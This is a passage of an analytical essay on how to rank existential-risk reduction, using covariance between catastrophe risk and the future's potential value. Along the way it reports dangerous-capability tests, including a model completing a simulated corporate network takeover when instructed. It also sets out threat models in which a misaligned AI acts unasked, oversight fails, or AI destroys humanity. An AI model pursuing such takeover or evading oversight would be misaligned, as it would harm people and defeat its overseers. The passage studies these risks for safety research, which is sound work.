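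It is unclear how far this result extends. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training), and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts. The tests on which the filtered models did just as well measured unrelated abilities. A vaccine researcher might well need the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed, and these tests would not detect that loss.

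Filtering training data probably works much better against some dangers than others. Much of a model's danger in biology comes from specialised factual knowledge, and a developer can leave out the documents that contain it. Mythos Preview's hacking ability, however, came from being good at programming and reasoning. Removing every document about hacking might make such a model less fluent in the subject, but it would still be good at noticing mistakes in code, a skill that also makes it useful to programmers. Danger may therefore be hardest to remove where it depends on the general skills that provide most of the benefit.

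### From dangerous ability to existential risk

A model that does well on a test of dangerous knowledge may still be of little help to someone who wants to cause harm. Hong and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that written tests don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a beginner can get useful advice from a model during a long and complicated task. They ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

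The models made no statistically significant difference. About 5 per cent of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it. This is a reason for caution about the test scores, but it doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the number who finished, from 5 people to 10 in a group of that size, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. For a typical single task, where success was more common, Hong and colleagues' best guess was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The rapid progress in hacking also suggests that the models in the trial were soon out of date.

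Hacking tests come closer to real harm, because the model carries out the attack itself. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete a second simulated network, modelled on industrial systems, but Epoch AI reports that the version released to Anthropic's partners later did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending either network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones is still uncertain.

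Even a successful attack on a well-defended company would be far from an existential catastrophe. For misuse to cause one, somebody has to want to do enormous harm, the attempt has to work against real defences, the damage has to spread across the world, and the survivors, if any, have to be unable to recover. Tests of dangerous ability mainly measure whether the attempt would work, and the other steps may become less likely even as that one becomes more likely. Suppose a new model raises the chance that an attempted biological attack succeeds from 1 to 2 per cent, but also helps people develop vaccines so quickly that a successful attack is only half as likely to become an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from each attempt would be the same as before, but a test of dangerous ability would show only the higher chance of success.

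Loss of control doesn't require a human attacker. The danger from an AI with the wrong goals depends on what it would do without being asked, which these tests don't measure. The Institute's researchers explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack the networks and gave it access to them, so the results show what it can do when asked. Two equally capable models could get the same score and differ completely in what they would do unasked.

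The evidence on benefits has a similar gap. A model's score in mathematics or programming is a rough guide to how useful it is now, but little evidence about V. These models also all exist in the same world, while ranking risk-reduction work depends on a comparison between different possible worlds. The results are still some evidence about that comparison. If hacking ability keeps emerging as a by-product of programming skill, then a world in which AI can become extremely capable is also one in which more people and more machines will have the means to do serious damage. No test of a model's abilities has measured how often they would use those means to destroy humanity's future.

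## Evidence from forecasts, surveys and market prices

Anyone estimating the existential risk from AI has to rely on what people expect, using surveys of the public or experts, or market prices that depend on investors' beliefs. But people's opinions of a technology's dangers tend to affect their opinions of its benefits, so their answers are hard to use as evidence of how the actual dangers and benefits are related.

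### How people judge risk and benefit

Starr had inferred acceptable risk from the dangers that people already lived with. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people directly in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). The 76 participants, from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, considered 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged only the benefits to society and others only the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as beneficial or twice as risky. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable.

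*How safe is safe enough?* reports little systematic relationship between the risks and benefits that people saw in technologies. But participants would accept more risk from more useful technologies. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit was 0.42 among those who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits, according to *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016).

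When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans in 2013, they again found no significant link between judged risk and judged benefit. Some of the average ratings show why:

| Item | Judged benefit | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 86 | 33 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 17 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 |

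This time, acceptable risk didn't rise with benefit either. One possible reason is that people had become more content with existing risks. They called the current level acceptable in 66 per cent of judgments, compared with 40 per cent in 1978. The original correlations were also weak, and with only 30 items a correlation of 0.31 would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

Other researchers have found that people see the more beneficial technologies as *less* risky. *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link* (Frank, 2022) found a correlation of −0.63 between perceived risk and benefit across 18 items when different people judged each, and −0.69 when the same people judged both. There is no natural list of items to use, and the choice may explain some of the disagreement, because a list with more items like vaccines and cigarettes will produce a more negative correlation than one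 with more items like nuclear power and food colouring.

### The affect heuristic

There is also a psychological reason for people's judgments of risk and benefit to be negatively correlated. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) linked this correlation to a person's overall opinion of a technology. People who like nuclear power, for example, tend to think it is both useful and safe, while people who dislike it tend to think it is neither.

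Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people use their feelings about a technology as a shortcut to judging its risks and benefits. If so, they should rely on those feelings more when they have little time to think. To test this, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items for risk and benefit. Some had about five seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they liked. The researchers then calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings for each item. A negative correlation meant that students who saw more benefit tended to see less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcohol, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07.

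In another experiment, more than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading short passages that each described only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't discuss benefits.

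This effect often did not appear. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction in 45 per cent of cases, did not change in 31 per cent, and moved in the same direction in 23 per cent.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high risks lowered benefit ratings by about one point out of ten, and reading about low risks raised them by about 0.7. Reading about large benefits lowered risk ratings by about 0.6, but reading about small benefits did not raise them.

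Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause. People might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Some of the inference might be sensible, since an industry with an excellent safety record may be well run in other ways. Whatever the cause, people's ratings of risk and benefit are not independent evidence.

Finucane and colleagues think that risk and benefit are probably positively correlated in the real world, because society would ban anything very dangerous and of little use. The same filter makes tolerated technologies a poor guide to technologies in general. If Finucane and colleagues are right, people see a negative correlation among tolerated technologies when the real one is positive.

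A survey about AI could find a positive correlation between judged risk and judged benefit if people mainly disagree about how much AI will change the world. People who think AI is mostly hype will expect little good or harm from it, while people who think it will transform the world may expect a great deal of both. If people instead disagree mainly about whether AI is good or bad, the correlation will be negative. Either result could occur whatever the true relation between risk and potential value.

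### Asking AI researchers

Experts know more about AI than the public does, but their survey answers have some of the same problems. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example of the worst.

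In the 2023 survey, about 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. The survey is now old, as AI has advanced greatly since then, but it shows that people can expect AI to be good on balance and still take the danger of extinction seriously.

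The survey answers don't show that these researchers think risk and potential go together. Extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are alternatives in this survey, and the probabilities of all the outcomes have to add up to 100 per cent. Someone who gives 60 per cent to extremely good outcomes can therefore give at most 40 per cent to extremely bad ones. This constraint pushes the two answers in opposite directions, whatever the respondents think about V.

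More importantly, the survey answers don't show how good the future would have been in the worlds where a catastrophe strikes. Two researchers might each give a 10 per cent chance to extinction, 45 per cent to an extremely good future and 45 per cent to a mediocre one. One might think extinction would come from an AI capable enough that it could otherwise have made the future extremely good. The other might think it would come from a badly run society whose future would have been mediocre even if it had survived. Their answers would be identical, but only the first researcher would think that risk is higher where potential is higher.

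### Differences between people and differences between worlds

Comparing respondents with each other doesn't solve this problem. In the following invented example, an optimist and a pessimist both think fast and slow AI progress are equally likely.

| Forecaster | Progress | V | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Slow | 100 | 1% |
| Optimist | Fast | 1,000 | 10% |
| Pessimist | Slow | 50 | 5% |
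| Pessimist | Fast | 500 | 40% |

If a survey asks only for overall estimates, the optimist reports an average V of 550 and a risk of 5.5 per cent, while the pessimist reports 275 and 22.5 per cent. The person who expects more risk expects less potential, so the correlation across respondents is negative, even though both think that fast progress would raise risk and potential together and so each believes the correlation across possible worlds is positive.

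Conversely, V and risk can be positively correlated across researchers even when no researcher sees a correlation across possible worlds. For example, one researcher might be certain that AI will be weak, with a V of 100 and a risk of 1 per cent, while another is certain that it will be powerful, with a V of 1,000 and a risk of 20 per cent. Neither sees a correlation across worlds because each thinks only one world is possible.

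However, someone who doesn't know which of these two to believe has to treat both worlds as possible, and for that person risk and potential are correlated. So disagreement among experts can be evidence of a correlation across worlds, but only if they disagree about what the world is like, not if one is merely more cheerful than the other.

### Conditional forecasts

It is better to ask each forecaster how likely a catastrophe is if AI progress is fast and if it is slow, and how good the future would be in each case if no catastrophe occurred. Each forecaster would also estimate how likely fast progress is. For both the optimist and the pessimist in the table, these answers would show a positive correlation that cannot be seen in their overall estimates.

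Asking forecasters for the risk in each scenario, the probability of each scenario and the overall risk also exposes inconsistencies. A forecaster might put the risk at 15 per cent with fast progress, 3 per cent with slow progress and 5 per cent overall, and consider the two speeds equally likely. The overall figure should then be 9 per cent, so at least one of the answers has to change.

Fast progress doesn't imply high potential. If AI reaches the same level in 2030 or 2050, the faster route may be riskier but have the same potential value. Testing for a correlation therefore requires estimates of potential value as well as estimates of risk under fast and slow progress. The affect heuristic may distort the value estimates, because a forecaster who has just imagined a frightening race to build AI may also give a gloomy estimate of the value of the survivors' future.

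A conditional forecast doesn't establish a cause. Progress might be fast because governments are competing, and the competition might also make developers careless. The risk would then be higher when progress is fast even if speed itself did no harm.

Researchers have put much more effort into estimating how likely catastrophes are than into estimating what they would destroy. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They state that their review covers probability, not severity. They write that probability is all one needs to know if every threat would cause human extinction, which is again the equal-severity assumption.

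Beard and colleagues find no single best method, but warn that people who study existential risk often repeat estimates from poorly applied methods when sounder ones exist. They recommend wider use of structured ways of questioning experts, such as the *Delphi technique*, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Researchers could easily ask a Delphi panel about V as well as risk. The panel's members could then find out whether they disagreed about how dangerous AI is or about what kind of future a catastrophe would prevent.

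### When the steps to catastrophe are linked

Forecasters often break AI risk into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the estimates. This works if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If forecasters instead multiply the overall probability of each step, they can miss correlations between the steps.

One suggestion is that more revolutionary AI would be both more tempting to deploy and harder to stop. If so, multiplying the average chance of unsafe deployment by the average chance that nobody can stop the AI would understate the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be modest or revolutionary. If it is modest, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody deploys it before it is safe, and then a 10 per cent chance that nobody can stop it, for a risk of 2 per cent. If it is revolutionary, the chances are 80 and 50 per cent, for a risk of 40 per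 cent. The total risk is 21 per cent, but multiplying the average chances of 50 and 30 per cent gives only 15 per cent.

The same error can occur when an analyst combines answers from different people. If one person gives the two estimates for revolutionary AI and another gives the two for modest AI, multiplying each person's own answers gives 40 and 2 per cent. Pairing one person's answer about deployment with the other's answer about stopping gives 8 and 10 per cent. If the analyst treats all four combinations as equally likely, the average falls from 21 to 15 per cent, because half of the combinations describe an AI that neither person expects.

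Checking whether people who give high answers to one question also give high answers to another wouldn't justify this mixing. If they don't, mixing their answers will barely change the average, but the check again confuses correlation across people with correlation across possible worlds. Respondents might all give the same average answer to each question, so the survey would show no correlation, even if they all believed that revolutionary AI would be worse on both counts.

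The analyst could reply that linked steps change the average but not the general picture. When several uncertain probabilities are multiplied, a low value for any one of them makes the result low, so many possible worlds have little risk and a few have a great deal. That may well be right, but it makes the correlation with V more important, because if most of the danger is in a few worlds, it matters a lot whether those worlds also have the best possible futures.

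*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which any of four things could save humanity from AI. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI, people might ban it, its goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 6.25 per cent.

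But people may need well-behaved AI to detect dangerous AI. Grossi supposes that half the chance of successful oversight depends on this help. If alignment has already failed, only the other half remains, so the chance of successful oversight falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The chance of destruction rises to about 9.4 per cent. Counting a ban as a further kind of oversight that has already failed raises it to about 10.4 per cent. But someone who had allowed for failed alignment when choosing the original 50 per cent would have no reason to make these changes.

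The estimates also depend heavily on which ways of surviving people leave off the list. Grossi points out that adding one unknown way, with an even chance of success, halves the original estimate to about 3.1 per cent. Adding four lowers it to 0.39 per cent. Trying one step may also affect the others. For example, a ban that failed after several years might leave researchers with outdated methods for controlling the AI that somebody eventually built.

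In the four-part model, the risk from extremely powerful AI is zero if science can never produce it, and 12.5 per cent in the original calculation if science can. Anyone who thinks that futures with such AI could also be much better will therefore see a positive correlation between AI risk and V, even before looking at evidence about how dangerous AI is. The model leaves out all other risks, so it doesn't show whether *total* existential risk is higher in worlds where such AI is possible.

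### What interest rates can reveal

Market prices seem to offer an alternative to surveys, because investors lose money if their expectations are wrong. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have considered what real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would look like if investors expected AI to transform the world.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, since an extra pound will be worth less to them then. The same is true of people who expect that they may be dead by then. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to attract lenders. Expecting explosive growth therefore has the same effect on interest rates as expecting extinction, although growth would be very good and extinction catastrophic.

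A standard formula makes this easy to see. If r is the real interest rate, then roughly

r = ρ + m + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, m is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is, as before, how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let ρ be 1 per cent and γ be 1.5. With growth of 2 per cent and no danger of extinction, the interest rate is 4 per cent. If investors come to expect growth of 6 per cent, it rises to 10 per cent. If they expect growth to stay at 2 per cent but see a 6 per cent annual chance of extinction, it also rises to 10 per cent.

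Low long-term interest rates would be some evidence that investors expect neither extinction nor large gains from advanced technology soon. But investors may not have considered extinction at all, and those who have can't easily profit from being right. Nobody would be left to pay them afterward, so they can gain only by borrowing and spending more beforehand. High rates are even harder to interpret, because heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

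Even if investors' beliefs were accurate and nothing else affected interest rates, a short-term rate would reveal almost nothing about whether risk and benefit are correlated. Suppose investors think two scenarios are equally likely: 2 per cent growth with no risk of extinction, and 6 per cent growth with a 6 per cent annual risk of extinction. The interest rate on a one-year loan is then about 9.8 per cent. If they instead expect the risk to accompany the slower growth, the rate is 10 per cent. Changing the correlation between growth and risk from perfectly positive to perfectly negative therefore raises the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

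## Ranking risk-reduction work by total risk

Neither surveys nor interest rates have shown how strongly existential risk is correlated with the potential value of advanced technology. But we can still work out how a given correlation would affect a ranking of risk-reduction work, and how strong it would have to be to matter.

Under the total-risk approach, a funder ranks work by how much it lowers the probability that some existential catastrophe occurs. The EA Forum wiki entry warns that this ranking can be wrong when a risk is more likely in high-potential worlds, but doesn't give the correction, which takes a few lines of algebra.

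### The covariance formula

Let V be potential value, and let R be 1 if a particular catastrophe occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Assume for now that the catastrophe destroys everything of value and that other risks are small enough to ignore. Then V × R is the amount the catastrophe destroys, which is V in the worlds where it strikes and nothing in the others. Removing the risk gains the average of this amount:

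E[V·R] = P(R) × E[V given R].

P(R) is the probability of the catastrophe, and E[V given R] is the average potential of the worlds where it occurs. Their product is the risk's *value-weighted contribution*. The total-risk approach uses only P(R).

The *covariance* of V and R, written Cov(V,R), is E[V·R] minus P(R) × E[V]. It is positive if the catastrophe is more likely in worlds with higher potential, and zero if V and R are uncorrelated. Rearranging gives

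E[V·R] = P(R) × E[V] + Cov(V,R).

The ice-cream seller's freezer had a cost of £26 a day, of which £18 was P(R) × E[V], the same as for the battery, and £8 was the covariance. If all the covariances are zero, ranking risks by probability alone gives the right order, because every probability is multiplied by the same E[V].

### Two risks in two kinds of world

Suppose humanity's potential is equally likely to be 10 or 1. Risk A occurs in 10 per cent of high-potential worlds and in no low-potential worlds. Risk B occurs in 8 per cent of worlds of each kind.

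| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, P(R) | 5% | 8% |
| Average potential where it strikes, E[V given R] | 10 | 5.5 |
| P(R) × E[V] | 0.275 | 0.44 |
| Covariance | 0.225 | 0 |
| Gain from removing the risk | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Gain after allowing for overlap | 0.46 | 0.40 |

B has the higher total risk, but removing A gains more. The last row accounts for worlds where both catastrophes would strike, in which removing only one saves nothing. If the risks are independent within each kind of world, this happens in 0.8 per cent of high-potential worlds and reduces each gain by 0.04.

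With only two risks, overlap reduces the gain from eliminating either one by the same amount, so it can't change which is better to eliminate. It can, however, change how partial reductions compare. In an EA Forum discussion, the philosopher Adam Elga considers two risks that humanity has a 90 and a 99 per cent chance of surviving. A small increase in the 90 per cent figure raises the overall chance of survival by 10 per cent more than an equal increase in the 99 per cent figure.

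A third risk could change the ranking even when we compare removing A completely with removing B completely. Suppose risk C destroys 70 per cent of high-potential worlds and no others. Saving a high-potential world from A is then worth only 3 on average, because C will probably destroy it anyway. This makes B rank first again.

The covariance can also be negative. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, supposes we don't know whether human violence will fade or keep returning in wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit a peaceful or a violent civilisation, but a world war is more likely to destroy a violent one. The danger of war therefore acts as a "fuse" that can end violent futures, and if those futures are bad enough, preventing war could do more harm than good.

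For example, suppose peaceful and violent futures are equally likely, and that peaceful futures are worth 10 and violent ones −4. War destroys 1 per cent of peaceful worlds and 10 per cent of violent ones, while asteroids destroy 1 per cent of each. Removing the asteroid risk raises expected value by 0.03, but removing the risk of war lowers it by 0.15. If violent futures are worth 2 instead of −4, removing either risk raises expected value, but removing the risk of war still adds less than half as much per percentage point of total risk as removing the asteroid risk.

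This argument assumes that war is good evidence that a civilisation will stay violent. Commenters on Trammell's post objected that wars can start by accident and that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances. Trammell accepted that much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work to prevent nuclear war reduces the risk of accidents, so it may not differ much from asteroid deflection in this respect.

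### When the ranking flips

In the example, high-potential worlds are ten times as good as the others. If they are instead k times as good, removing A gains 0.05k and removing B gains 0.04k + 0.04. The gains are equal when k is 4, so total risk gives the right ranking when k is below 4, but A should come first when k is higher. Overlap doesn't affect this threshold.

Correlation has a limited effect on the ranking. When half of all worlds have high potential, the average potential of the worlds where a risk strikes is always less than twice the overall average. So if B were at least twice as probable as A, B would rank first however large k was.

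The limit is looser if high-potential worlds are rare. Suppose only one world in ten has high potential, and A, whose overall probability is still 5 per cent, occurs in half of those worlds. A then ranks first once k exceeds about 1.7. The correction therefore matters most when a risk is concentrated in a few unusually good worlds, and people know least about those worlds.

### Tractability

Funders can seldom remove a risk completely. Suppose a million pounds would remove either a fifth of risk A or a quarter of risk B. Ignoring overlap, the gains are 0.10 and 0.11, so the money should go to B even though A's value-weighted contribution is larger. Removing one percentage point of A gains 0.10, compared with 0.055 for B, so A is the better choice unless the same money removes at least 1.8 times as many points from B.

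The value of risk-reduction work also depends on which catastrophes it prevents. One commenter on Trammell's post suggested that AI alignment research makes the most difference in worlds where alignment is neither very easy nor very hard. The average potential of these worlds may differ from that of all the worlds that AI would destroy.

Suppose the high-potential worlds are of two equally common kinds, worth 16 and 4, and A is equally likely to strike in both. Suppose also that alignment is too hard in the worlds worth 16, so safety research prevents catastrophes only in the worlds worth 4. If the research halves A, it gains 0.10, which is less than the 0.25 calculated from the average potential of 10. Halving B in both kinds of world gains 0.22. A funder therefore needs to know the average potential of the worlds that the work would save.

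Some work also reduces risk for longer. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán contrasts a law restricting computing power for AI, which a new government might repeal after five years, with an asteroid shield that could work for thousands of years. In one of his examples, the risk of extinction is about 0.22 per cent a year for a century and 0.01 per cent a year after that, and the world ends after 10,000 years regardless. Halving the risk for the first five years gains about 29 years' worth of value, and halving it for the first fifty gains about 290.

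### Unequal severity

The formula assumes that nothing of value is left after a catastrophe. Ord suggests in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that at most about a tenth of V could remain after an existential catastrophe. If a tenth did remain, the gain from preventing the catastrophe would be 10 per cent lower. In the two-world example, this would cut the gain from removing A from 0.50 to 0.45, just above the 0.44 for B. If A left more than 12 per cent of V, B would rank first.

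*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that how much value remains after a catastrophe may depend on its cause. After a pandemic that killed everyone, another intelligent species might eventually evolve, though the philosopher Andreas Mogensen says this is very unlikely in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate. In the same debate, the philosopher Will MacAskill mentions that it might be possible to make a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future even if it kills everyone. If that worked, an AI catastrophe would be less severe than the formula assumes.

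Hellish catastrophes can have a larger effect. Suppose one in ten of B's catastrophes leaves a future worth −10 instead of 0. The gain from removing B then rises by 0.08, to 0.52, which is more than the gain from removing A. A small chance of an outcome much worse than extinction can therefore cancel the effect of a strong correlation between risk and potential.

### Work that changes V, and the Maxipok dispute

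We have so far assumed that risk-reduction work prevents existential catastrophes without changing how good the future would be if none occurred. If this were generally true, Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, would be reasonable. Under this rule, someone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* shows how this rule can do harm, with the example of a strong world government that removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but makes the future worth 5 per cent less. Setting up this government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent. A correlation like the one in the two-world example wouldn't be enough to justify it. If the 1 per cent risk fell entirely on high-potential worlds, removing it would save about 1.8 per cent of the future's expected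 value, still far less than the 5 per cent lost.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which *Against Maxipok* summarises, calls the two terms of its formula *existential impact* (from the change in risk) and *trajectory impact* (from the change in the value of survival). These names can be misleading when risk and potential are correlated. In the two-world example, removing A raises humanity's chance of survival from 87.4 to 92 per cent. It also raises the average value of the surviving futures from about 5.26 to 5.5, because a larger share of the survivors are high-potential worlds. About 0.24 of the 0.46 gain in expected value therefore counts as existential impact and 0.22 as trajectory impact, although removing A doesn't make any surviving civilisation better. Removing B has no trajectory impact, because B is equally likely in both kinds of world. Following Maxipok can therefore mean choosing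 the wrong risk to reduce, even if preventing catastrophes is the only way to improve the future.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if Dichotomy were true, so that every future was either nearly worthless or close to some fixed high value. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a third defence of Dichotomy, which is that the best use of resources might produce vastly more value than almost any other. The futures of societies that devoted themselves to that use would be enormously good, and those of all other societies would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

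Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived light and sound rise only with the logarithm of physical intensity, and pleasure may do the same. The paper takes no position on the idea, but its argument that different groups may divide up space also counts against this defence.

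A different defence of Maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Mogensen worries that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions will fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that some arrangements may become permanent this century. He thinks this is quite a bit more likely than extinction. For example, an AI enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly and check the copies for changes. If star systems are easy to defend, the groups that settle them first might keep them indefinitely. Mogensen's first guess is that extinction is at least as likely as such permanence, but he says he hasn't thought about it much.

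According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, even if only extinction had permanent effects, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives, rather than to follow Maxipok. The survival rule would give no priority to AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone could carry on such a civilisation itself.

Ord compares lowering risk with improving the future by their effects on the future's expected value. Raising humanity's chance of surviving near-term dangers from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies that value by 81/80, or 1.0125. Making every moment of the future 1.25 per cent better would do as much good. But Ord warns that many improvements would have happened eventually anyway, so making them sooner only helps until then. Preventing extinction avoids this problem because nobody could reverse extinction later.

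Bringing all progress forward by a year usually does much less good than reducing existential risk. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, Ord estimates that a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. If the invention that eventually destroys humanity also arrives a year earlier, the net effect is that humanity exists for one year less.

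MacAskill thinks work on improving the future will stay neglected, because governments already have strong reasons to prevent extinction. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill doesn't expect them to spend that much, but thinks spending will rise as the dangers become clearer. Tremlett objects that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions.

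### A few worlds of enormous value

When a ranking depends on V, a few very speculative worlds can dominate it. Suppose the two-world example also includes a one-in-a-million chance that the future could be worth a billion, and that risk D strikes in 1 per cent of these worlds and nowhere else, while A and B never strike in them. D then has a probability of one in a hundred million, which makes it five million times less likely than A. Yet removing D gains 10, twenty times as much as removing A. If somebody argues that the future in these worlds could be worth a trillion, the gain rises to 10,000.

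The enormous worlds affect the ranking only if some risks are more likely in them than others. If A and B also struck in 1 per cent of them, each would gain 10, and A would rank first again, followed by B and then D. But B would overtake A if A struck in 1.1 per cent of these worlds and B in 1.2 per cent, a difference too small for any existing evidence to detect.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the difficulty is very general. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving ten years. Each further exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every exchange looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹.

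Beckstead and Thomas call someone *reckless* if they would make every exchange, giving up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one. Someone who refuses at some point, however much the next ticket offers, is *timid*. The only way to be neither is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that one option could beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. Weighting risks by unbounded potential value is reckless in this sense.

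One way to avoid recklessness is to put a ceiling on the value a future can have. If no future can be worth more than 100, removing D gains at most one millionth, and the speculative worlds hardly matter. MacAskill finds a ceiling attractive when he considers a happy civilisation that stays in the solar system for five billion years. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars. If value grew in proportion to the stars settled, people should trade that civilisation for a slightly better than one-in-10²² chance of settling them all, even though they would almost certainly go extinct. He calls that conclusion "wild", but says the alternatives are "also really problematic".

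Beckstead and Thomas describe some of the problems. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is already very close to the maximum possible value, and a coin toss gives a person either that life or an hour of misery. Making the happy life 10⁷⁰ times longer would add almost nothing to its value, so it wouldn't make up for adding a second hour of misery to the other outcome.

If value has a ceiling, the ranking of risks on Earth can also depend on distant aliens. Suppose the value of the universe is W/(W + 1), where W is its total wellbeing, so that value never reaches 1. Suppose also that humanity's future would add either 10 or 1 to W. If humanity is alone, these futures are worth about 0.91 and 0.5. The better one is 1.8 times as good, less than the 4 times needed to put A first, so B comes first. But if distant civilisations already have a wellbeing of 1,000, humanity's better future adds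 about 9.9 times as much value as its worse one, and A comes first.

*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the same point in general terms. If humanity can change only a tiny part of the universe's total value, people who believe value has a ceiling should act much like people who don't. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), which studies theories of this kind, leaves open how they evaluate existential risk when there is a large population elsewhere. So a ceiling on value does not reliably keep speculative worlds out of a ranking.

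Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. But any possibility consists of many less probable ones, so describing almost anything in enough detail could make it negligible. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the most extreme outcomes, up to some fixed total probability. That avoids this problem but makes decisions depend heavily on where the cut-off falls. A one-in-100,000 chance of saving everyone might count for nothing while a very slightly larger chance of saving one person counts in full.

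The small probabilities are unreliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. A one-in-a-million estimate for the enormous worlds could be just as far off in either direction.

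None of these replies removes the objection, but a funder doesn't have to settle it before using the formula. The funder can calculate the ranking with and without the speculative worlds to see whether including them changes it. If it does, the funder should be open about relying on a guess about those worlds.

### Whether anyone can estimate the correction

Even in ordinary worlds, nobody knows how good the future would have been if a particular catastrophe hadn't happened. Trammell asked how to estimate this but didn't answer the question. One commenter on the post had used this reasoning in many comparisons but wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion. Another doubted that it deserved more than a few days' study, though their quick guess was that it would favour work on AI over nuclear war.

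However, a ranking doesn't require absolute values. If we ignore overlap, removing A is better than removing B whenever

E[V given A] / E[V given B] > P(B) / P(A).

In the two-world example, the right-hand side is 1.6, so a funder only has to judge whether the futures A would destroy are, on average, more than 1.6 times as good as those B would destroy. They are about 1.8 times as good, so A ranks higher by a fairly small margin.

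*Sensitivity analysis*, which checks whether changing the assumptions changes the answer, shows that the result is fragile. Suppose A still has an overall probability of 5 per cent, but some of its catastrophes happen in low-potential worlds.

| How many times as good high-potential worlds are | Share of A's catastrophes that must happen in them for A to rank first |
|---|---|
| 5 | more than 95% |
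| 10 | more than 87% |
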